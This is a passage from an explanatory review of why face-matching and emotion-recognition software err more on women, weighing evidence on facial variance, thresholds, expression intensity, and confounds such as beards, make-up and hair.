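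The second possibility is reasonable, because about 73% of the people in ArcFace's training data were men. Unequal numbers can't be the whole explanation, since women in MORPH still clustered sooner with the gender-balanced network. But the reversal in Asian-Celeb means the result depends on the network and the pictures as well as gender. Albiero and colleagues suspect that other differences between web pictures, which vary more in lighting and pose, affected the scores in that dataset.

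### A test that uses pixels instead of a trained network

Albiero and Bowyer had earlier avoided this problem by using eigenfaces, an older technique that describes each face as a mixture of standard patterns of light and dark. The first pattern accounts for as much of the variation between pictures as any single pattern can, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. They calculated the patterns separately for women and men and counted how many they needed to account for 95% of the variation.

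| Dataset | People of each sex | Patterns for women | Patterns for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, white | 2,798 | 187 | 222 |
| MORPH, African-American | 5,929 | 229 | 287 |
| Notre Dame, white | 169 | 82 | 80 |

Albiero and Bowyer conclude that two different women look more alike on average than two different men. They argue that any face matcher that ignores sex when scoring similarity is therefore likely to give pairs of different women higher scores, whatever its training data.

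The number of patterns needed to account for 95% of the variation is weak evidence that women's faces are more alike, because it measures how many ways faces differ, not how much. If every woman's face moved halfway towards the average woman's face, women would look far more alike, but the number of patterns would stay the same.

The Notre Dame result also counts against the argument. Women in that dataset needed slightly more patterns than men, yet pairs of different women scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than pairs of different men, the same difference as among white people in MORPH. Albiero and Bowyer point out that the Notre Dame dataset is small and over 90% of the people in it are aged 18 to 29. When they drew a sample of the same size and ages from MORPH, the result resembled Notre Dame's. So the count of patterns seems to depend on the sample and does not reliably predict which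 sex will have more false matches.

They also selected the men whose faces the main patterns reproduced best, which gave a less varied group. The similarity scores for pairs of these men moved closer to women's. This suggests that less variety can raise the scores, as one would expect when men are chosen for having typical faces, but it doesn't establish that women's scores are high for the same reason. The researchers couldn't reproduce the result for African-Americans, because even the selected men needed more patterns than the women.

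### Do women's faces vary less in shape?

To explain the similarity, Albiero and colleagues cite measurements of young white adults in North America:

| Measurement | Women | Men | Women smaller by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face height | 172.5 mm | 187.5 mm | 8.0% |
| Face width | 129.9 mm | 137.1 mm | 5.3% |
| Jaw width | 91.1 mm | 97.1 mm | 6.2% |
| Distance between outer eye corners | 86.8 mm | 89.4 mm | 2.9% |

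Women's faces being smaller on average does not mean that they vary less. If a photographer printed every man's portrait 8% smaller, the men would be just as easy to tell apart. Face-matching software also rescales faces before comparing them, which removes most of the difference in overall size. The 2020 paper asserts that women's faces have a smaller range of size and shape "as a matter of biology", but the 2021 paper calls the link between facial measurements and similarity speculation.

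The anthropologists Kleisner, Tureček and colleagues measured variety more directly in *How and why patterns of sexual dimorphism in human faces vary* (2021). They marked 72 points on each of 1,317 photographs of people from eight countries, who had neutral expressions and had removed make-up if possible. After scaling all the faces to the same size, they calculated the average squared distance of each group's faces from that group's average shape.

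This variance was 0.0042 for men and 0.0037 for women. Part of the difference came from variation between populations, and after the researchers allowed for that, the figures were 0.0032 and 0.0030. The square root of the variance gives the typical distance from the average face, which was about 6% smaller for women in the first comparison and 3% smaller in the second. Both differences were statistically significant, but the figures for single countries varied widely:

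| Country | Variance, men | Variance, women | Women's typical distance as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.0049 | 0.0027 | 74% |
| Romania | 0.0048 | 0.0029 | 78% |
| Turkey | 0.0040 | 0.0030 | 87% |
| Brazil | 0.0032 | 0.0028 | 94% |
| Namibia | 0.0037 | 0.0033 | 94% |
| United Kingdom | 0.0033 | 0.0032 | 98% |
| Czechia | 0.0037 | 0.0037 | 100% |
| Cameroon | 0.0043 | 0.0046 | 103% |

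Across countries, variation in men's faces was not correlated with variation in women's faces (r = −0.01). Precise figures would probably be correlated, so the large differences in Colombia and Romania may be due in large part to who was sampled.

*Toward a New Approach to Cross-Cultural Distinctiveness and Typicality of Human Faces* compares Czech and Turkish faces and reports no significant difference between men and women in how much their faces vary (p = 0.149). Women's variance was still about 8% lower in both countries, which makes the typical distance about 4% smaller. The study is therefore compatible with the slight difference that Kleisner and colleagues found.

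*How Sex Shapes Facial Morphology in Adults* (Solazzo, Gibelli and colleagues, 2026) used 3D face scans of 172 men and 170 women in Italy. It excluded anyone with a beard or moustache, which is useful because beards could make men look more varied in photographs. Men's faces were 5.3% larger on average. The standard deviation of overall face size was 3.4% of the average for men and 3.1% for women, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study did not compare how much face shape varied within each sex.

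They did find that sex accounted for only about 10% of the variation in facial shape, and Da Silva, Hoskens and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring sexual dimorphism in human faces*, found a smaller effect in American adults. Most of the variation is therefore between people of the same sex. Measurements of individual features also overlap, by 20% to 50% according to *The influence of gender and ethnicity on facemasks and respiratory protective equipment*, a review of face dimensions, with women's typically about 92% of men's.

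Women's faces probably vary slightly less in shape, but it's unclear whether a difference of a few per cent could produce the gap in false matches. Skin texture, complexion and hair can also help a matcher distinguish people, and these studies did not measure them.

Differences between ethnic groups are another reason not to treat similarity scores as a measure of anatomy. On one collection of real faces, Geradts found a false match rate about twelve times as high for African faces as for white ones. In a different sample of people, Kleisner and colleagues found that the African faces were not significantly less varied than the European ones. A matcher can evidently produce very different false match rates for groups with similar variety in facial shape.

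*FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing comparison of face-matching algorithms by NIST, the US standards agency, attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity and notes that they occur even in excellent photographs. But it adds that a group's scores can shift because the group is underrepresented in an algorithm's training data.

Geradts tried to correct such shifts by comparing each photograph with a fixed set of other faces and adjusting its scores accordingly. On blurred FairFace pictures, this lowered the ratio of women's false match rate to men's from 1.4–1.7 to 1.1–1.3. Rescaling the scores should not have helped so much if women's faces simply contained less information about identity. But on two other sets of pictures, versions of the correction did not narrow the gender gap.

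### A simple model of expression errors

A simple model illustrates how greater similarity between faces would likely affect emotion recognition. Its numbers are invented, so its results are not findings about real systems.

Suppose a program measures one quantity, such as how far the lip corners have risen, and must decide whether a person is neutral or smiling. The average measurement is 0 for neutral faces and d for smiling ones. People differ from these averages along a bell curve with standard deviation s. The program labels a face "smiling" if the measurement is above a threshold t. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

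Share of smiles missed = Φ((t − d)/s)

Share of neutral faces labelled "smiling" = Φ(−t/s)

With the threshold halfway between the two averages, at t = d/2, both shares equal

Error = Φ(−d/2s)

The table shows what happens when women's faces vary less, and then when something else also differs. The average error assumes equal numbers of neutral and smiling faces.

| Case | d | s | t | Smiles missed | False smiles | Average error |
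|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Women vary less | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Women vary less, threshold too high for them | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 26.6% | 3.0% | 14.8% |
| Women vary less and smile less strongly, threshold halfway | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Women vary less and smile less strongly, men's threshold | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 22.7% | 10.6% | 16.6% |

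Less variety among women's faces, on its own, lowers the error from 15.9% to 10.6%, because fewer women have a neutral face that resembles a smile, or the reverse. This advantage nearly disappears if the program learned its threshold from men and that threshold is 0.5 too high for women. It disappears completely if women's expressions register as smaller.

The shape measurements suggest that 0.8 exaggerates the difference. If women's faces vary 3% less than men's, the error falls only from 15.9% to 15.1%, and if they vary 6% less, to 14.4%. A benefit this small is easy to outweigh. At 3% less variety, for example, a threshold 0.5 too high would raise women's average error to 18.2%, above men's.

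Real networks combine hundreds of measurements. Also, how much faces vary in overall shape may differ from how much they vary in the few features that separate two expressions. For example, women could have more similar noses without having more similar smiles. Face-matching scores are an especially poor guide to s, because matchers learn to ignore expression as far as possible.

### Evidence that differences between people cause errors

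Experiments support the model's assumption that differences between people get in the way of reading expressions. *Norface* (2024) presents a method that redraws every face as the same target person, while trying to keep the expression unchanged, and then trains a network on the redrawn pictures. Redrawing the faces consistently improved action-unit detection, whichever of several target faces the method used. For emotion recognition, the method scored 4.2 points higher on RAF-DB and 5.0 points higher on AffectNet than earlier methods that try to ignore identity.

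If making everyone look like one person helps emotion recognition, it would be odd if a natural resemblance among women harmed it. The comparison is inexact, though, because the method removes nearly all differences in identity, whereas women's faces vary only slightly less than men's.

*DeepFN* (2021) comes closer to a direct test, although it concerns action units, not emotion labels. The researchers trained detectors on either women or men and tested them on both genders. They did this with the original faces and with versions that had individual differences in appearance removed.

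| Faces | Trained and tested on the same gender | Trained on one gender, tested on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% | 52.6% |
| Individual differences removed | 60.2% | 57.7% |

Removing individual differences raised the average scores by about 5 points. The detectors also scored higher on women than on men, whichever gender they were trained on. If similar faces made expressions harder to read, one would expect the opposite. But the women in the study also moved their faces more intensely, which could explain the result by itself, so it isn't clear evidence that similarity helped.

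A better test would use a dataset such as KDEF, in which the same people pose every expression. For each sex, researchers could measure how far apart two expressions lie in a network's 512 numbers (the model's d) and how much people vary in that direction (its s). Comparing d and s with the network's errors would show whether similarity matters. Researchers do not seem to have done this yet.

### Do systems learn a threshold that suits men?

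In the model, a threshold learned from men harms women only if women's facial measurements differ from men's on average. The brow is a plausible example. Kleisner and colleagues found that the eye region differed more between the sexes than any other part of the face, and that men's brows sit closer to their eyes. A program that learned from men how low an angry brow should be might therefore miss anger in a woman whose brow dropped just as far but started higher.

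This would fit the results of Pahl and colleagues, whose two tools both scored better on men for the lowered brow. The error comes from a difference between the average man and the average woman, so it could occur even if women's faces varied as much as men's or more.

In *DeepFN*, detectors scored 2.4 points lower when tested on the gender they had not been trained on, and 2.5 points lower after researchers removed individual differences. Training on the other gender therefore seems to lower scores modestly, and this may come from how women and men move their faces as much as from how they look at rest. But these losses are averages over both directions, from men to women and from women to men, so they don't show that women lose more.

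Results for emotion labels are less consistent. *Assessing Gender Bias in Predictive Algorithms using eXplainable AI* (2022) describes models trained on men only, on women only and on both. The model trained on men recognised surprise and sadness well in both sexes, but it was much less accurate on women's fear than on men's, and often mistook women's fear for happiness. Taken alone, that result might suggest that the cause is a threshold that suits men.

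The model trained on women was also poor at recognising women's fear, which it confused with disgust and happiness. If the first model had failed only because it was trained on men, training on women should have solved the problem. Those pictures of frightened women were probably difficult for another reason, such as weak or ambiguous expressions.

### Do women show weaker expressions?

In the model, weaker expressions would disadvantage women even with a threshold chosen for them. But most of the evidence on smiles suggests that women's are stronger than men's.

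*A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions* (McDuff, Kodra and colleagues, 2017) reviews electrode studies that found stronger activity in women than in men in the muscles that raise the lip corners and the brows. These studies measure the muscles directly, so their results don't depend on how software reads a face. But most of the research on sex differences in facial movement used only 10 to 100 people.

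McDuff and colleagues used webcams to record 1,862 people in five countries watching advertisements. Software then detected facial movements in more than five million video frames.

| Movement | Videos of women with the movement | Videos of men with the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| Inner brow raised | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Brow furrowed | 19.3% | 22.0% |

Women's smiles also lasted longer, and their brow furrows were shorter. These figures measure how often and how long people made each movement, not how strongly. Someone who frowns rarely may still frown hard, so the lower rate of brow furrows does not show that women's frowns are weaker.

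In *Demographic effects on facial emotion expression*, Fan, Lam and Li (2021) measured the intensity of expressions in 4,800 Flickr photographs labelled "happy", with equal numbers for each combination of gender, race and age group. On a scale from 0 to 5, women raised their lip corners 0.16 points more than men, a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. Women and men did not differ overall in how far they raised their cheeks. The lip-corner difference appeared among white and Asian people but not among African-Americans.

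In the model, increasing d from 2 to 2.17, with s at 1, would lower the error from 15.9% to about 14%. The effect on a real system is unknown, but the direction favours women. Annotation bias probably did not create the difference. If people label women "happy" for fainter smiles, the women's pictures should contain weaker smiles than the men's, but Fan and colleagues found stronger ones. Their software could have overestimated women's smiles, though, as the two models in the University of Jena test may have done.

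People's expressions also depend on what they are doing. In *Moderation Effect of Emotional Expressivity*, researchers used FaceReader, a commercial emotion recognition program, to measure people's expressions as they watched films and described events from their own lives. Men showed weaker happy expressions than women when they recalled positive events (p < 0.001). During positive films, men had stronger neutral and disgusted readings than women, but those differences were much less certain (p = 0.027 and p = 0.042).

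Anger seems to be the expression most likely to be weaker on women's faces. McDuff and colleagues cite evidence that women are more likely than men to suppress visible anger. If suppression leaves a fainter expression instead of none, software would miss more of women's anger. But in electrode studies of the muscle that furrows the brow, women showed more activity than men when they watched videos of snakes or imagined emotional situations, though not consistently when they looked at pictures of facial expressions.

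Measuring brow intensity in web pictures labelled "angry" would not settle the question. If annotators need to see a more strongly lowered brow before they call a woman angry, they will leave out women with fainter expressions, and the women they label angry will have more intense expressions than angry women usually do.

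## The case for beards, make-up and hair: what happens when they are controlled

Many men have beards, many women wear make-up, and women's hair more often covers part of the face. Software that seems to do worse on women may be responding to one of these traits rather than to gender itself. If so, the gap in accuracy should shrink or vanish when researchers compare men and women with the same traits.

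Controlling for hair and beards removes most of the gender gap in face matching in some sets of photographs, but not all. There is less evidence on emotion recognition, and most of it concerns smiles. Beards and make-up seem to affect how often software detects a smile, but explain only part of the difference between men and women.

### How a trait can stand in for gender

Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, measured how much these traits differ in MORPH. Software found facial hair in 70% of white men's pictures and 90% of African-American men's, but in almost none of the women's. The men's figures are probably too high, because in a check by hand the software correctly classified 81 of 100 clean-shaven white men but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African-American men. Allowing for such errors, the true shares are closer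 to 65% and 70%. Scalp hair typically filled 40% to 50% of the cropped picture for white women and less than 20% for men.

A trait could affect emotion recognition by hiding a movement, as a fringe does when it covers a lowered brow. It could also change how a face looks at rest, as when a beard makes the jaw seem longer. Or a network could learn to associate the trait with an expression, for example if most people wearing lipstick in its training pictures were smiling.

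A trait can create a gap even if the system treats both groups identically, just as the mix of expressions did in the RAF-DB example. Suppose a system is 80% accurate when the brow is visible and 70% accurate when hair covers it, for men and women alike. If hair covers the brow in 40% of women's pictures and 10% of men's, overall accuracy is 76% for women and 79% for men, a 3-point gap due entirely to hair.

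### Matching pictures and editing them

Researchers can check for this by choosing test pictures in which the trait is equally common among men and women. In the example, the gap would disappear. But the matched pictures may still differ in lighting, the person's age or anything else that nobody measured.

The alternative is to make counterfactual images by changing the trait in a picture and keeping the rest as constant as possible. Liang and Balakrishnan (2023) argue in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* that changing one trait at a time can reveal causes, while ordinary test photographs reveal only correlations.

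In research on gender classification, *Gender Shades* found especially high error rates for dark-skinned women. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias* (2020) found the same pattern with a standard network and ordinary photographs, then tested edited faces. According to Albiero and colleagues, hair length, facial hair and age affected the errors in that test, but skin colour did not.

### Face matching: the first controls left the gap in place

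In their 2020 study, Albiero and colleagues tested several suspected causes of the gender gap in face matching. They measured how well the network separated pairs of pictures of one person from pairs of different people, using d-prime:

d′ = (difference between the two average scores) ÷ √((SD₁² + SD₂²)/2)

SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. A higher d′ means the network confuses the two kinds of pair less often. The table shows how far women's d′ was below men's, first with all the pictures and then with only those that met one condition.

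| Pictures kept | MORPH, African-American | MORPH, white | Notre Dame, white | AFD, Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.62 | 1.38 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Neutral expression | 1.53 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Head level, within 5 degrees | 1.73 | 1.29 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Forehead free of hair | 1.47 | 1.34 | 1.46 | – |
| Women without make-up | – | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

No condition closed the gap. Excluding women with make-up had the largest effect, narrowing the gap by between 22% and 37%. But make-up can't explain the widest gap in the table, the one for African-American women, because the software found make-up in only 58 of their 5,782 pictures. When the researchers applied all the conditions to that group at once, the gap was still 1.48.

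Without make-up, two pictures of the same woman had higher similarity scores, as one would expect if make-up changes from day to day. But pictures of two different women also had higher scores, so leaving out make-up reduced false non-matches and increased false matches. This contradicts the idea that make-up makes women look alike. Different styles of make-up may instead help a matcher tell women apart.

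### Face matching: equalising the visible face

The 2020 study had checked only whether hair covered the forehead. In their 2021 study, Albiero and colleagues examined the whole face, using a program that labels each pixel as skin, eye, hair, clothing and so on. They found that women's pictures showed less of the face on average. Women's hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face, and men's chins reached slightly lower in the picture.

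The researchers first blacked out the area that showed face in fewer than 10% of women's pictures. Then they paired each woman's picture with the man's picture whose visible face overlapped most with hers:

Overlap = (pixels that are face in both pictures) ÷ (pixels that are face in either)

This left 4,730 pictures of each sex for white people and 12,383 for African-Americans in MORPH, and 16,573 of each sex in Asian-Celeb. For most points in the picture, the shares of men's and women's pictures that showed face there now differed by no more than 5 percentage points.

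In both MORPH groups, women's false non-match rate fell to about men's level or slightly below it. In Asian-Celeb, the difference narrowed, but women still had more false non-matches. The researchers then equalised make-up in two of the datasets, which left 2,702 pictures of each sex for white people in MORPH and 7,820 of each sex in Asian-Celeb. Women's false non-match rate fell further relative to men's in MORPH, and the difference in Asian-Celeb narrowed again.

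These results are good evidence that covered faces cause many of women's false non-matches. They don't isolate hairstyle, because the amount of visible face also depends on the size and shape of the face. The method selects men whose faces are as covered as the women's, so it explains the gap but doesn't make the network better at recognising women.

In both MORPH groups, however, women still had more false matches than men after the researchers equalised how much of the face was visible. They therefore turned to the clustering experiment and suggested that women's faces are naturally more alike than men's.

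### Face matching: removing beards as well

Bhatta and colleagues proposed another reason for the difference in false matches. Two different men are easier to tell apart if only one has a beard or only one is bald. Among white men in MORPH, pairs of different men had lower similarity scores when only one had facial hair than when both or neither did. Men's low false match rate may therefore depend partly on their beards.

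To test this, they removed every picture of someone who was bald or had facial hair. They then paired each woman's picture with the man's picture whose hair covered the most similar part of the image, and kept the pair only if the overlap was above 0.8. They did this for both MORPH groups and for white people in a Notre Dame collection, using ArcFace and a network trained on equal numbers of men and women.

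In this study, d′ measures the distance between women's scores and men's, so a value near zero means there is almost no gender gap.

| Photographs and network | Different people, before | Different people, after | Same person, before | Same person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH white, ArcFace | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| MORPH African-American, ArcFace | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
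| Notre Dame white, ArcFace | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |
| MORPH white, balanced network | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.260 | 0.028 |
| MORPH African-American, balanced network | 0.410 | 0.085 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| Notre Dame white, balanced network | 0.204 | 0.023 | 0.261 | 0.091 |

Bhatta and colleagues conclude that the gender gap largely disappears, which is convincing for false matches among African-Americans. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier for similarity scores, a distance of 0.509 would give women about nine times as many false matches as men, while a distance of 0.129 would give them less than twice as many.

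With ArcFace, three quarters of the original gap between white women's and white men's scores for pairs of different people remained in MORPH. By the same calculation, women's false match rate would fall only from about three times men's to a little over twice men's. So hair and beards explain only part of the difference there, and women's faces may be slightly more alike for other reasons.

Matching also discarded most of the data. It left 2,127 pictures of African-American women, 684 of white women in MORPH and 344 of women in Notre Dame, or 6% to 9% of the original women's pictures in each group. To check whether such small samples could have produced the result by chance, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of the same size from the original pictures. For different African-American people, the random samples had an average distance of 0.503 with ArcFace and a standard deviation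 of 0.019, so the matched result of 0.129 is far outside the range expected by chance.

The results for same-person pairs are much less certain, lying only 0.8 to 2.3 standard deviations from the random averages. The 684 matched pictures of white men in MORPH came from 522 people, so at least 360 of them had just one picture and contributed no same-person pair. Bhatta and colleagues warn that some of these figures may be unreliable. Still, the 2021 study reached a similar conclusion about false non-matches with many more pictures.

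### Why the three studies disagree

The 2020 study removed pictures with hair over the forehead but kept those with hair over the cheeks, ears or jaw. The 2021 study controlled for hair in all of these areas, which is probably why women's false non-matches fell so much.

But its hair-finding program recognised scalp hair, not beards. A bearded chin almost certainly counted as visible face, so the men in the equalised pictures still had varied beards while the women had none. This would have kept men's false match rate low. When Bhatta and colleagues removed the beards, the difference in false matches shrank. The clustering experiment had the same weakness, so some of the variety it found among men's faces may have been facial hair.

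Later research on men alone supports this account. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) reports false match rates for four ethnic groups of men and two networks. In every case, the rate was 20% to 39% lower when one man was clean-shaven and the other had a beard on his chin than when both were clean-shaven.

*Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) found that the more two men's facial hair differed in size, the lower their similarity score was. With one threshold for everyone, the false match rate among African-American men was nearly 10 times as high for the worst combination of beards as for the best. Among white men, it was about 25 times as high. A threshold that depended on the amount of facial hair reduced both ratios to below 2. Beards can therefore create differences among men as large as the tenfold gap between women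 and men in the 2020 study.

None of this applies directly to emotion recognition. A beard helps face-matching software tell two men apart, but it doesn't help software tell a smile from a neutral mouth, and may well make that harder.

### Adding beards and make-up to smiling faces

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) ran the closest test on expressions in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*. They trained a network on CelebA to detect smiles, then edited artificial faces and tested how the network's output changed.

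A second network, the generator, turned a list of 128 numbers, z, into a picture of a face, G(z). To find out how to add a goatee, the researchers took the lists for 800 real pictures with goatees and 800 without. They fitted a flat boundary between the two sets and took the direction d at right angles to it. The edited picture is G(z + d). Both sets had the same share of men and the same share of smiling faces, the latter so that the edit would not also add or remove a smile.

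The table shows how often an edit changed the smile detector's classification. The first column of figures covers faces the detector classified as smiling before the edit, and the second covers the other faces.

| Edit | "Smiling" became "not smiling" | "Not smiling" became "smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Add a goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Add stubble | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Remove a beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Add heavy make-up | 1.6% | 12.4% |
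| Add lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |

Denton and colleagues looked at examples and saw no change in the mouth with most of these edits. If they are right, the detector was responding to features that should not affect its results, and whenever an edit changed the result, at least one of the two results was wrong.

Their error rates on real CelebA photographs suggest that the effects are smaller in practice. The detector missed 5.0% of women's smiles and 11.2% of men's. It saw a smile on 16.5% of unsmiling women and 11.9% of unsmiling men. Denton and colleagues don't list beardless men separately, but their rates can be worked out, because

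Men's error rate = b × (rate with a beard) + (1 − b) × (rate without a beard)

Here b is the share of men with beards. The published rates imply that b is about 34% for smiling men and 40% for unsmiling men. The same method works for women and make-up, assuming that almost everyone with a beard is labelled "male" and almost everyone with heavy make-up is not.

| Group in real photographs | Smiles missed | Smiles seen on unsmiling faces |
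|---|---|---|
| Men with beards | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Men without beards | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| Women without heavy make-up | 7.4% | 13.2% |
| Women with heavy make-up | 4.1% | 19.0% |

Comparing the two middle rows roughly controls for beards and heavy make-up. The gap in wrongly detected smiles nearly disappears, falling from 4.6 points to 0.4. The gap in missed smiles falls from 6.2 points to 3.5, and the detector still misses more of men's smiles. Leaving out women with heavy make-up accounts for most of each change, and beards contribute little.

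Class-wise accuracy is 0.8 points higher for women than for men in the full set, and about 1.6 points higher when the comparison includes only beardless men and women without heavy make-up. This increase is small enough to be chance, but the gap did not shrink, so beards and make-up do not explain why this detector was slightly more accurate on women.

The effect of a beard was larger in the edited faces than in these photographs. Adding a goatee made the detector miss 12.4% of the smiles it had detected before. Among real men, it missed 13.0% of smiles on those with goatees and 10.9% on those without beards, a difference of about 2 points. This may be because the edits changed other things too, or because men with and without goatees smile differently, which could hide part of a real effect in the photographs.

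A detector might respond to make-up because it was more common in smiling pictures during training. The error rates imply that people wore heavy make-up in about 50% of the smiling pictures and 31% of the unsmiling ones, and had beards in about 11% and 18%. If the training pictures were similar, knowing only that a person wore make-up would multiply the odds of a smile by about 1.6, and knowing only that they had a beard would multiply them by about 0.6. This is stereotypical imbalance again, with make-up or a beard as the clue instead of gender. Annotators who see happiness more readily in women's faces could strengthen the association.

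### Making a face more masculine or feminine

Denton and colleagues deliberately did not edit gender itself. Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, did. Their network separates a picture into a gender value, a, and a description of everything else, and then redraws the face with a different value of a. They kept the changes only on the skin of the face, so hair and background stayed the same, and they held smiling and apparent age fixed. They call a classifier counterfactually fair if

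P(label | face redrawn with a) = P(label | face redrawn with a′)

for any two values a and a′.

They made seven versions of each picture, from very feminine to very masculine, changing only the face, and sent them to image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. For each label, they fitted a straight line to how often it appeared at each level of masculinity, relative to the gender-neutral version. The slope was −0.273 for Clarifai's "secretary" and +0.254 for IBM's "scientist", so "scientist" became more common by about a quarter of its neutral level for each unit of added masculinity.

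This shows that commercial services respond to gendered features of the face even when hairstyle stays constant. But the published gender results are mainly about occupations and include no emotion labels. Two of Clarifai's emotion labels, "happiness" and "cheerful", did become slightly more common as faces were edited to look more Black, with slopes of 0.034 and 0.044. Rhue's audit of basketball players had found more negative emotion scores for African-American men, so these effects probably differ between services and sets of pictures.

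The method changes the whole face at once, so if a service labelled the feminine version "happy" more often, we could not tell whether the brow, the jaw or the make-up was responsible. We would need separate edits, like those of Denton and colleagues, to find out.

### Beards and anger

Research with human observers covers anger, which the smile detector could not measure. In *Sexual Selection, Agonistic Signaling, and the Effect of Beards*, Craig, Nelson and Dixson (2019) found that 219 people recognised anger, but not happiness, faster and more accurately on bearded men. To check whether beards make any negative expression easier to see, they also tested sadness with 90 people and found no such benefit.

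Craig and colleagues then ran a computer-based emotion classifier, which reproduced the effect of beards. This is the most direct evidence that a gendered trait affects how software classifies anger. They suggest that beards change the apparent structure of the face, perhaps by making the jaw look larger. The result fits that explanation, but a classifier trained on people's labels could also have learned their associations between beards and anger.

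*Beards Increase the Speed, Accuracy, and Explicit Judgments of Facial Threat* (Dixson, Barkhuizen and Craig) tested the same idea on 106 people and reached a similar conclusion about anger. *Facial hair may slow detection of happy facial expressions* (Dixson, Spiers and colleagues, 2022) complicates that conclusion. It used photographs of ten men who had posed both clean-shaven and after at least eight weeks without trimming their beards, so each man served as his own comparison and the photographs needed no editing.

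In one experiment, 40 students had to find an angry or happy face among neutral ones.

| Face to find | Clean-shaven | Bearded |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 1,047 ms | 1,055 ms |
| Happy | 1,112 ms | 1,187 ms |

When people searched a crowd of faces, beards slowed them by about 75 milliseconds if they were looking for happiness but made almost no difference if they were looking for anger. In another experiment, a beard on the face they were looking for did not change the advantage of anger over happiness. Searching a crowd is a different task from naming an expression, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that a beard sometimes works by hiding a smile rather than strengthening a scowl.

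Either effect would push software towards the pattern suspected in Hosseini and colleagues' results, with anger easier to detect in men and happiness in women. A test on clean-shaven men should find smaller gaps for both emotions. But in the CelebA photographs, beards added less than 1 percentage point to the share of men's smiles that the detector missed, so the effect on happiness may be slight.

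### Make-up and perceived emotion

Make-up may weaken the appearance of anger. In *Light makeup decreases receivers' negative emotional experience* (2021), 39 people rated how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion on a face was. With light make-up, they rated angry faces 0.17 points less negative and sad faces 0.09 points less negative. Make-up made no detectable difference to ratings of happy or neutral faces.

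The result for neutral faces differs from the smile detector's, which often changed from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the researchers added make-up. Light make-up may be too subtle to have the same effect, or the detector may have learned to associate make-up with smiling in a way that people don't. The ratings also measure how negative an expression looks, not whether people can identify it, so a woman could look slightly less angry and still be recognisably angry.

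### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have balanced beards, make-up and hair between men and women and then measured the gender gap across the seven expressions. The calculation from CelebA comes closest, but it covers only smiles, leaves out hairstyle and compares groups that may differ in age and other ways.

The main obstacle is that too few pictures would be left after matching. Bhatta and colleagues kept only 6% to 9% of their pictures of women. At that rate, the RAF-DB test set would go from 45 pictures of angry women to three or four. AffectNet's training set has about 7,000, of which 400 to 600 would remain. That might be just enough to detect a 5-point gap in recognising anger, but researchers would have to keep those pictures out of training.

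Photographing the same people several times would avoid this loss. Men could pose each expression with and without a beard, and women with and without make-up and with their hair loose and tied back. Dixson and colleagues already have such photographs of angry, happy and neutral men, so researchers could start by testing current emotion recognition systems on those. If a system recognised anger more often when the same men had beards, the beard would be the likely cause, since their facial structure would be the same.

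### What matching and editing can't separate

Editing one trait in a picture usually changes others too. Denton and colleagues noticed that adding make-up sometimes lengthened the hair or removed a beard, because make-up, long hair and the absence of a beard go together in the generator's training photographs. The size of this side effect depends on the angle between the directions for the two traits. If the directions for "make-up" and "no beard" both have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, a full step towards make-up is also a step of cos θ towards no beard. At 60 degrees, an edit meant to add make-up would go half as far towards removing a beard as an edit meant to remove it.

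Human raters could check whether an edit had altered the expression or another trait. Denton and colleagues recommend such checks but relied on their own inspection. For their work on face matching, however, Liang and Balakrishnan had human observers judge whether pairs of artificial faces looked like the same person.

Matching has the opposite weakness, because the photographs are real but the people who remain are unusual. The men in Bhatta and colleagues' matched set were clean-shaven, not bald, and had hair that covered about the same area as the women's. A system could perform equally well on these men and women and still perform worse on most women than on most men.

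Men's and women's faces still differ when beards and make-up are controlled for. Men have lower brows on average, and a lower brow made faces look angrier in Becker and colleagues' experiments. Software could therefore still rate a clean-shaven man as angrier than a woman without make-up.

There is also disagreement about whether to treat these traits as separate from gender. Denton and colleagues argue that a beard may be strongly associated with a gender but does not define it, and that researchers should edit visible traits rather than try to switch a person's gender. On this view, it is informative to find that a detector reacts to lipstick, whoever wears it. But people also use lipstick, beards and hair to present themselves as women or men, so removing all of these traits removes part of what "gender" means in a photograph.

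This creates a practical problem for any matched test on web pictures. MORPH takes each person's sex from public records, but in most expression datasets annotators or a classifier judge it from appearance. Those judgments will probably be less accurate if researchers keep only long-haired men without beards and women without make-up. Mislabelling people's sex shrinks the measured gap, so the gap could narrow after matching even if hair, beards and make-up did not contribute to it.

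## Does the cause decide whether the gap is unfair?

Software may misread a woman because her hair covers her brow, even if nobody who built it made an obvious mistake. Some researchers conclude that the software isn't sexist, because her hairstyle caused the error. Others think the cause makes no difference to the woman, and that software that works only for people with certain appearances is badly designed.

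The cause of the gap matters a great deal for repairing a system and deciding who is to blame, but less for whether the people the system misreads have a fair complaint. An innocent cause is not in itself a defence under European discrimination law.

### The argument from causes

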